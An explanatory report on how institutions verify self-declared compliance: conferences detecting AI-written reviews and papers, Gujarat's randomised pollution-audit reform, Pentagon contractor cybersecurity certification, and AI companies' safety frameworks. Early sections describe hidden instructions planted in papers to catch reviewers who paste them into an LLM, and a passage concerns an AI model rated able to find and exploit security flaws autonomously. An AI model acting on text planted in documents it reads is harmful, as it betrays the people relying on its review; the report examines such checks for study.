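The computer scientist Ben Recht calls the check a "sting operation" in Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026). NeurIPS used a similar method later that year and drew the same complaint. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a NeurIPS reviewer, who wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and a co-author of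 the detection method, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text.

Shah offers an impression, not a measurement. ICML's check was also less secret than the word "sting" implies. The organisers announced in December 2025 that they would use automated tools to detect LLM use. They did not announce the method, but they say it was publicly known for almost the entire review period. Only people who had accepted Policy A faced a penalty. It is hard to see how a conference could enforce such a promise without looking for breaches, and reviewers who kept the promise lost nothing from the search.

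Hidden text can harm authors, though. Auer told The Transmitter that he initially rejected a NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions, and that he withdrew his complaint after finding similar text in a second paper. Authors at ICML faced the same risk, since the conference forbids them to plant instructions that manipulate reviews. Two days into the reviewing period, ICML told reviewers that it would not penalise papers for text that was only meant to detect LLM use.

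The penalty also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong. A paper could be rejected because one of its authors broke the rule while reviewing someone else's work. The others had little chance to prevent it, because ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer. The organisers had given notice of such penalties in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, which lists a breach of the LLM policy among the failures that can lead to the rejection of all of a reviewer's submissions, regardless of merit. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, also warned group leaders that they could lose papers over abuses they knew nothing about, and urged them to work closely with their co-authors.

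Advance notice makes the penalty predictable, but not fair to a student whose co-author cheated. Reciprocity is the better defence. Each paper receives several reviews from other people, and its authors owe reviews in return through the person they nominate. If that person breaks the rules, the authors have not met that obligation. A penalty aimed only at the reviewer, such as a ban on submitting the following year, would spare the co-authors but give them less reason to choose a conscientious reviewer.

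Nobody disputes that the check catches mainly careless users. Agarwal and colleagues concede that it is not hard to circumvent and may find only "some of the most egregious and careless uses". Several survey respondents praised it but called it "already obsolete". The punishment is therefore uneven, since a reviewer who hid the same breach more carefully probably kept their paper. The organisers answer that even a limited check found hundreds of broken promises. That justifies the penalties already imposed, but the check will probably find fewer breaches each year as reviewers learn about it.

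Recht complains more broadly that ICML enforced an arbitrary policy, based on a survey with 74 responses, in a reviewing system that was already meaningless. The survey was a poor forecast. About half of its respondents said they would require Policy A as authors, but authors required it for 29% of papers. However, the organisers let authors and reviewers state their own preferences, so the survey's errors affected few people. His criticism of the reviewing system is harder to answer. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and when respondents suggested how conferences could help, their most common request was less work per reviewer.

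A different design could help with partial-use rules such as Policy B, under which LLM text in a review is weak evidence that the reviewer broke the rule. For 2027, ICLR asks reviewers who polish their reviews with an LLM to submit the unpolished original and all their prompts. Senior organisers can compare the original with the final review, and a substantial mismatch counts as misrepresentation. Reviewers could still have an LLM write the "original". ICLR forbids this and may use AI detectors to find it. But organisers can at least see what changed between the two versions, which they can't learn from a signature or a pair of hidden phrases.

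## NeurIPS 2026 position papers: attestations checked with a detector and version histories

In the same year that ICML checked whether reviewers had kept their promises, NeurIPS did the same for authors in its position paper track, which publishes papers that argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The track's chairs ran the submissions through the AI detector Pangram and rejected 178 of 969 papers without full review. For another 123, they required proof that the authors had followed the rule.

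The position paper track allowed AI in the research behind a paper, but people had to write most of the paper, using AI "only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". At submission, authors had to describe any AI use and attest that they had not broken this rule. A breach could disqualify every paper they had submitted to the track. In a NeurIPS (2026) statement, the chairs explain that AI-generated prose can read smoothly while departing from what the authors meant, which leaves reviewers to do the checking that the authors skipped.

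### How Pangram scored the papers

Pangram splits a paper into windows of about 250–350 words and estimates the probability that each one contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability is above 75%, and the paper's score is the share of windows it flags. A score of 100% means that Pangram flagged every window, which can happen even if AI didn't write every word.

Of the 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100% on the detector. The chairs compared them with papers from other years and venues, including FAccT, a computing conference whose papers resemble position papers. The FAccT papers from 2022 predate ChatGPT.

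| Papers | Number scanned | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS dataset and evaluation papers, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS dataset and evaluation papers, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
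| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

(The chairs count 969 position papers in their text and 971 in their table.)

None of the 159 papers from 2022 reached 50%. With a sample of that size, the true rate for human writing of this kind could still be as high as 2.3%, which is far below 70.5%.

The 2025 figure for position papers is less reliable. NeurIPS (2025) received nearly 700 that year, so the scan left out about 160, and papers that failed early may have contained more AI text than the rest. But the 2025 rate would match the 2026 rate only if nearly all the missing papers had scored 100%.

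The attestation clearly didn't keep AI-written papers out, though it may have reduced their number. The dataset track is a poor guide to how much, because it had its own rules and attracts very different papers. The comparison also depends on how the increase is measured. The share of papers scoring 90% or more rose by 31 percentage points among position papers and 8.5 points among dataset papers, but this was less than a fourfold increase for position papers and about a twelvefold increase for dataset papers.

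The default windows can exaggerate AI use. Pangram may flag 300 words because of one AI-written paragraph, and a few such paragraphs spread through a paper could give it a very high score. The chairs therefore repeated the scan with windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

That fall is partly a correction of the exaggeration and partly a loss of sensitivity, because Pangram has less text to judge in a shorter window. The chairs tested this on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. All ten scored 100% with the default windows. With 100-word windows, the average was 91%, and three papers fell below 90%. With 50-word windows, the average was 62%, and none reached 90%. The chairs chose 100-word windows, accepting that they would miss some AI-written papers so that the evidence against the ones they flagged would be stronger.

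### The thresholds

The chairs combined the new scores with other evidence, including what the authors had declared.

| Score | Other evidence | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None required | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
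| 80–89% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved compliance |

About 123 papers scored 90% or more, but the first row contains only 77. The rest are probably in the second row because their authors had other suspicious papers, but the chairs don't explain this. The 123 papers in the last row are a different group.

For the 22 papers in the third row, the declaration decided the outcome. If a paper scored 60%, the chairs sent it on to review if its authors had declared some AI use, and rejected it if they had denied using AI or left the declaration out. Authors at most journals have little reason to fear a false "no", but here it led to rejection on moderate evidence.

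The thresholds also indicate how many authors had declared AI use. About 605 papers scored 50% or more with the 100-word windows, and the chairs took no action on roughly 304 of them. If the chairs applied their table consistently, all 304 came with a declaration of some AI use. So did the 123 papers in the last row, or the chairs would have rejected them outright. That makes at least 427 of 605, or 71%, compared with at most 25% of the authors whose abstracts Pangram flagged at the AACR's cancer journals. Computer scientists may be more open about AI. But declaring AI use didn't settle whether it was within the rule, since these authors had all attested that it was, and the chairs doubted the attestations for 123 papers.

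Many journals don't act on a missing declaration. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes three recent requests to review papers that he considered largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required disclosure, but the authors' disclosures were missing or incomplete. He told the editors, who said they would do nothing. Munger relied on his own reading, so he could have misjudged a paper, but the editors apparently didn't check.

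### Version histories as proof

The authors of the 123 papers had until 15 June, about two weeks, to supply their evidence. They had to send a link to an online copy of the paper with its version history, and to identify three versions:

- one from before they used AI, with the substance of the paper already in place
- one from immediately after the most substantial AI edits
- the paper as submitted.

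They also had to analyse the changes and show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the text afterwards. The chairs would consider equivalent evidence, and authors who didn't want to appeal could withdraw.

Suppose an author wrote a rough draft in March, had an LLM reword it in April, and spent the next week correcting it. The March version shows which arguments the author already had. If a new argument appears in the April version, the LLM probably supplied it. The later corrections show that someone read the LLM's version. A detector can't establish any of this from the submitted text alone.

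This proof doesn't quite match the rule, though. An author whose LLM had reworded every sentence without adding an idea could pass, even though that goes well beyond copy-editing. The rule also allowed AI in the research, but authors had to use the first version to show that they had developed the content "independent of AI". Someone who worked out an argument with a chatbot and then had an LLM polish the draft might fail for something the rule didn't forbid.

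The rule did not tell authors to keep a version history either. Anyone who had kept saving over a single local file would have had nothing to send. Most researchers in Oxford University Press's survey kept no records of their AI use, but some of them will still have had a version history, because online editors often save one automatically. A dishonest author could fake a history by retyping AI text in small pieces, but would have to invent a convincing series of drafts and spend much longer than it takes to tick a box.

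NeurIPS appears not to have published the outcome of the appeals. In its June newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) repeated the totals of 178 and 123 but did not report how many authors had appealed, won their appeals or withdrawn. This is the most important gap in the case, because if most of the 123 had produced convincing version histories, the 80% threshold would have caught many compliant authors. A low success rate would be harder to interpret, because some compliant authors would have had no history and others might have withdrawn to avoid the work.

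Editors can also question authors, which doesn't require old files. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news article, covers a trial at the machine-learning journal TMLR in August 2026. Nihar Shah, who was also ICML's scientific integrity chair, picked ten papers that were about to be rejected and invited their authors to talk about the work. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one didn't turn up. For three of the remaining seven papers, the authors couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant. TMLR rejected all ten papers. Because Shah picked papers already heading for rejection, the trial doesn't show how common this is among ordinary submissions.

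Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, including Shah, tested an automated version in *greCAPTCHA* (2026). An LLM wrote eight questions about each paper, and 31 researchers each took one test on their own paper and one on an unfamiliar paper. A randomly chosen own-paper score was higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about 90% of the time. Such a test can show that authors understand a paper well enough to take responsibility for it, but not who wrote the text, which was the question at NeurIPS. An author who had carefully studied an AI-written paper could pass. Payan and colleagues also warn against treating a failed test as proof of a violation.

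### Objections to the rejections

Many of the accused authors had used AI and said so. The chairs therefore needed to know how often Pangram flags AI editing that the policy permits. They couldn't estimate that from the 2022 FAccT papers, because nobody had edited those with ChatGPT. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) describes the same problem for any conference that uses a detector to enforce a rule permitting some AI use.

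The chairs tested permitted editing on only ten passages, each 100 words from a different FAccT paper. They had GPT-5.5 change the passages in various ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden edits but none of the permitted ones. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if GPT-5.5 had written 20% or less of it.

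Even with no flags in ten passages, the true flag rate for a given kind of permitted edit could be as high as 31%. Scattered errors would rarely matter, because the chairs acted only if Pangram flagged at least half of a paper's windows, and usually 80%. But an author may put the whole paper through the same tool with the same prompt, and if Pangram wrongly flags that kind of edit once, it could do so on every page. The chairs also tested only one model. Their result is hard to reconcile with *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, in which Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly edited abstracts. The two tests may have differed in their prompts or in what they counted as a flag, but ten passages are too few to dismiss the higher figure.

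The number of wrongly rejected papers depends heavily on how often the thresholds caught compliant papers, which is unknown. If they caught 1% of them, at most ten of the 178 rejections were mistakes. At 5%, up to 48 could have been, more than a quarter. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want conferences to set a tolerable error rate before they see any cases. Researchers who ran a detector audit described by Chicago Booth make a similar proposal, with a cap of 0.5% as an example. Pangram did best in their audit. The NeurIPS chairs announced no such cap and chose their window size only after seeing the first results.

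Denying the 178 papers an ordinary appeal is harder to defend. The chairs rejected 77 of them on the score alone, whereas Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that a detector's report should never be enough for a sanction. Agarwal and colleagues report that ICML's organisers avoided general AI-text detectors and had a person confirm every match. At NeurIPS, an author whose paper scored 91% had no regular way to present even a perfect version history. Of two papers scoring 85%, one could get an appeal while the other could not, because a co-author of the second had a different paper rejected. Letting everyone appeal would have meant up to 301 dossiers instead of 123. This would have added a lot of work, but it would have protected authors from the errors that the chairs were least able to rule out.

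Authors could also reasonably disagree about what the rule meant. When the chairs designed their test, they classed heavy line editing, reorganising paragraphs, repeated rounds of human and AI revision, and translation as "borderline permissible". An author who had drafted a paper in Korean and translated it with an LLM could not have known whether the rule allowed this. The chairs concede that their terms are ambiguous and that norms are still emerging, and say they therefore set conservative thresholds.

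The chairs' reply on the burden of proof is that nobody can tell from the finished text whether authors used AI extensively but responsibly. They think the research community shouldn't have to find out, so authors who rely heavily on AI should document their process. That condition is fair if authors know about it before they start writing, but in 2026 they learned what evidence they needed only after submitting. The chairs expect such records to become standard in future years, which would remove much of this objection.

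### ICLR 2026: detectors only as a first filter

ICLR allowed much more AI use than the NeurIPS track but asked for fuller disclosure. It required authors to state any LLM use both in the paper and on the submission form, and held them responsible for whatever the LLM produced. An LLM could produce all of the research, provided a human author was accountable for it.

In November 2025, a Pangram scan caused alarm by classing 21% of ICLR's reviews as fully AI-generated and 9% of its papers as more than half AI text, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). ICLR responded that it would reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. But it would use detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection, and would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

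ICLR rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%) for procedural or content violations of all kinds, and the organisers don't report how many involved undisclosed AI use. They say they enforced the LLM policies largely by flagging AI-generated reviews and finding references to publications that don't exist, so an author who concealed heavy LLM use but cited real papers seems to have run little risk. The organisers could have checked whether submissions with high detector scores lacked declarations, as the NeurIPS chairs did for the 22 papers, but they don't report doing so.

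Their checks guarded much more carefully against false accusations. They notified area chairs about a review only if two detectors classed it as entirely LLM-generated, and the area chairs then considered this when judging the review's quality. Software compared each paper's reference list with bibliographic databases and the web. It made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people looked at every paper with a flagged reference, and authors could appeal against a rejection.

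### ACL 2026: citations that don't exist

The language-processing conference ACL rejected papers for false references regardless of how the references were produced. During final checks on papers it had already accepted, ACL found more than 100 that cited non-existent literature. Software flagged possible cases, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed them. The chairs rejected the papers, "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". The conference's governing body later decided that the authors had to resubmit through the normal process, so the papers lost their place at ACL 2026.

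Invented citations had been growing more common. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found non-existent citations in nearly 300 papers from ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) reports that at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers contained an invented reference, and describes the NeurIPS board as uncertain what to do about them.

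A false citation is much easier to prove than a broken promise about AI use. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) point out in *Phantom References* that a reference either leads to a real work with matching authors or it doesn't. A wrongly accused author can produce the cited work, without needing old drafts or arguing about a probability.

This check enforces the authors' duty to verify their sources, which is a small part of what an AI-use attestation covers. It can't detect false results or a false statement about who wrote the paper. Authors could let an LLM write everything, deny it on the form, and still pass by spending an afternoon checking their references.

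## Factory emissions and defence cybersecurity: self-reports put under audit

Unlike the editors and conference chairs who checked authors' statements, commercial auditors often depend for their income on those they check, because the company being audited usually chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator changed that arrangement for a random half of the factories in a study. Auditors then reported most of the violations they would otherwise have hidden, and the worst polluters cut their emissions. The US Defense Department also planned outside checks of many contractors' reports on their own cybersecurity, but suspended the requirement in July 2026, before it took effect.

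### Auditors whom the factories paid

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because ordinary inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who spent about a day there in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

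Audit teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose it. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the samples. An honest auditor also risked losing the customer to a more lenient one. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

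### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and kept the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, plants had to use auditors the researchers picked at random. Plants could no longer shop around for a favourable report, so auditors gained nothing from a reputation for leniency. Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported. This covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit.

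Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck, but the visits were unannounced. In the first year, auditors faced no stated penalty if their readings didn't match the recheck. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy while keeping the average fee the same. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

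### How much the auditors had hidden

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at plants in both groups. The table compares their readings with the auditors' reports. (The figures for the new rules are calculated from the study's statistical estimates.)

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
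| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by 81%. Auditors correctly reported only about a third of over-limit readings under the old rules, and about six in seven under the new ones.

The auditors' numbers were also suspiciously similar. Under the old rules, 73% of their readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, fell in a narrow band just below the limit. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that band, and 59% were over the limit.

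Part of the gap could have a more innocent explanation, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters properly that day, whereas the colleges arrived unannounced. But that wouldn't explain why nearly three quarters of the readings fell in the same narrow band, and plants under the new rules had the same opportunity.

The improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors either. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' readings under the two sets and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules.

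### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants and found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also influenced the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

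Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The board's penalties explain this pattern well. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up less than 10% of its responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit, but more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit. Truthful audits made every plant more likely to be caught, but a plant slightly over the limit still faced little risk of a severe penalty.

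### Which part mattered

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package because the sample was too small to test the parts separately, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The parts also depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditor, a lenient one will keep winning business despite occasional rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. And even an auditor whom the researchers pick at random can't do the job if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

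When bonuses for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old rules. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but they began for everyone at the same time, so something else may have changed that January.

Rechecks may also have worked without the other changes. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old rules, auditors whose clients had just been rechecked became more accurate at the old-rules plants, even though these plants still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If rechecks do work on their own, that is encouraging for journals, which can't have someone else make an author's declaration but could recheck a random sample.

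More inspections alone seem an inefficient remedy. The researchers tested them in a second experiment at the same time, and their grant report, reproduced on Grantome, describes the resulting improvements as costly because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up. Reliable audits could make inspections more efficient by showing the regulator which plants to inspect.

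Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the audit reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that these numbers are far from definitive and rest on strong assumptions.

### After the experiment

The board's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, so they took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and they receive a fixed fee. The board had not introduced the independent on-site rechecks by 2019, and its officials scrutinised the reports themselves instead, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which supported the study. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later.

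Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports how accurate the audits have been since 2015, so it is unknown whether the gains lasted. The 81% reduction came from a package that included rechecks. Duflo and colleagues expected higher pay to achieve little without monitoring, so the system Gujarat adopted may well be less effective than the one they tested. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but did not adopt them, and in 2019 their rules still let factories certify their own compliance once a year.

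In Surat, devices now measure some factories' particulate emissions continuously, so there is much less need to trust an auditor's visit. J-PAL describes an experiment in which half of 344 factories that already had these devices joined a market for trading emissions permits. Those in the market emitted 20–30% less than the others. Both groups had the devices, so the reduction came from the market, which gave factories a financial reason to pollute less.

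### Defence contractors who grade themselves

About 200,000 companies supply the US Defense Department, and many of them keep sensitive government information on their own computers. Since 2016 the department has required contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information" to meet 110 security requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Such information is not secret but needs protection under a law or government policy. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. GAO gives no failure rate, so the size of the problem can't be compared with that of the false reports in Gujarat.

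In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a self-assessed security score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. This law makes companies liable for knowingly false claims for government money, usually for three times the government's loss plus penalties.

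A whistleblower brought the case and received $851,000 of the settlement. The law allows private citizens to sue on the government's behalf and keep a share, which gives employees a strong reason to expose a false statement. No journal gives co-authors a comparable incentive to report a false AI declaration.

Liability can take years to establish, though. MORSECORP settled more than four years after it reported its score, and for almost two and a half of those years, until the company corrected the score, the government could have relied on a number that was 246 points too high. Liability also covers only false statements that a company makes knowingly or recklessly, so a contractor who honestly misunderstands a requirement may escape it. The consultant's finding mattered partly because, after it, the company could no longer plausibly claim to believe its own score.

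### The planned move to outside certification

The Defense Department established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020 to check whether contractors met requirements that already applied to them. After complaints about complexity and cost, it simplified the programme to three levels. The table shows the design before the suspension.

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Security requirements | Who assesses |
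|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

Contractors would still generally assess themselves at Level 1, but few would at Level 2. Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm, reports that the department expected 35% of its contractors to need an outside Level 2 assessment and only 2% to be able to assess themselves at that level. Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply, so even those with an outside certificate vouch for themselves between assessments.

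Contractors can look for an outside assessor in an online marketplace run by The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits assessors for the department. This resembles Gujarat's old system more than the reformed one, because assessors compete for customers who want to pass. As safeguards, assessor organisations must be accredited, follow a code of conduct, and pass a government assessment of their own security. But Gujarat's auditors also needed certificates and could lose them, and that did not keep them honest. CMMC assessors may be much more reliable, since there is no comparable evidence on them. Random rechecks by the government's own assessors would be the obvious way to find out.

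### The suspension

The programme's first phase began on 10 November 2025 and allows the department to require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. The second phase, due a year later, would have required many contractors to get outside assessments. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase and gave a task force 60 days to recommend reforms, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026).

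The underlying security rules still apply. Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, notes that the first phase also remains in force. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department is relying on self-assessments and government-led checks during the pause. In September, the department was reviewing more than 1,100 industry responses, over half of which supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) says the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have announced whether compulsory outside certification will return.

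### Cost, capacity and outdated certificates

Small businesses make up roughly three quarters of the contractors. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that "prohibitive compliance costs", a severe shortage of assessors and complex timelines were driving them away from defence work. In 2021 the department estimated that a single assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. SC Media cites an estimate that achieving compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion.

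Only part of that money is a cost of certification, because contractors with controlled information already had to meet the 110 requirements. A company that has to spend heavily to meet them before an assessor arrives probably wasn't meeting them before, whatever it had reported. The assessment and the paperwork are new, however, and they burden a small company more because it has fewer contracts over which to spread the cost.

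The shortage of assessors is harder to dispute. By December 2025 The Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessor organisations. If 35% of 200,000 contractors needed an outside assessment every three years, each organisation would have to carry out about 250 a year. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the programme needed thousands of assessors. GAO found that the department had not documented how it would deal with insufficient capacity. Officials said they could waive the requirement, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose. The Cyber AB runs the assessment market and so has an interest in keeping it. It defends the market-based model but supports cutting unnecessary costs and duplicated paperwork.

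Certificates can also become out of date, since a contractor could pass an assessment and then let its defences decline for most of the next three years. CMMC still uses a version of the security standard issued in 2020, although a new version came out in May 2024. Davies wants the programme to focus less on assessments at a single point in time.

Self-assessment has the same problem with dates and less evidence behind it. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that surveys by two security companies found that contractors' confidence had risen while their ability to prove compliance had fallen behind. *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (MeriTalk) describes another industry survey, in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it despite the pause. The companies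 behind these surveys sell security products or services, so their respondents may not be typical.

The department has asked industry for ideas on "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government. Gujarat's rechecks suggest one way to do this with few assessors. Contractors could keep assessing themselves while government teams reassessed a random 5% of the 70,000 or so that would have needed outside certification. Spread over three years, that would take about 1,200 assessments a year instead of 23,000. Most false scores would still be missed, but every contractor would face some risk of a visit, and the department would learn how accurate the scores are. A large error could also become evidence in a False Claims Act case.

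## AI companies: safety frameworks, legal duties and outside assessors

The leading AI companies also attest to their own conduct by publishing rules for handling dangerous models and then reporting on whether they kept them. For years, outsiders had little to check these reports against except the companies' other publications. In 2026 a California law began to penalise materially false statements about compliance, the EU gained the power to evaluate models itself, and Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors into their offices. One assessor found that Anthropic sounded more confident in its public account of an important risk than in its private one. But the companies still choose their assessors and can redact what they publish.

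### What a safety framework commits a company to

A safety framework is an AI company's published rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and for the safeguards those capabilities require. Examples are the Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Preparedness Framework from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, prototyped the underlying idea that a developer should strengthen its safeguards as it measures greater capabilities in its models.

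A framework consists largely of if-then promises. The company sets a threshold for a capability that could do great harm and tests new models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company has to apply the framework's safeguards. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never placed a model at this level, and doing so committed the company to stronger safeguards.

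That judgement is fairly credible because it was inconvenient for OpenAI, just as the Nature authors' admissions that they had not randomised were inconvenient for them. The opposite judgement, that a model is still below a threshold, saves a company time and money and is much harder for outsiders to check.

| What the company promises | What outsiders can see | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|
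| To publish thresholds and safeguards | The framework and its revisions | Drafts and internal guidance |
| To test its models | The results it chooses to publish | Full results, and tests of unreleased models |
| To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold | The conclusion and a summary of the reasons | Confidential data and disagreement among staff |
| To apply safeguards | How the public version of the model behaves | Security measures and controls on internal use |

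Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on the last column. Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer helped answer the question. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. They may have been the best-informed people anywhere, but they worked for the company whose model they were judging, and readers of the report could not question them. In its original review, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

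### Scores based on what companies publish

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders test the companies' models, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's controls. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

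Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

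The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this area as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only 17% fits the company scores, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two others can only have met one each, for a total of eight out of 48 possible points.

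Companies also scored badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34.4%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies earned those points by default because they made no models that generate sound or images. Without the default points, the overall average would be about 50%.

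These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company could guard its weights well and say nothing, since describing the defences might help an attacker, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could also earn a point by describing a practice it followed only some of the time. Wang and colleagues deliberately ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so they compared one set of company statements with another.

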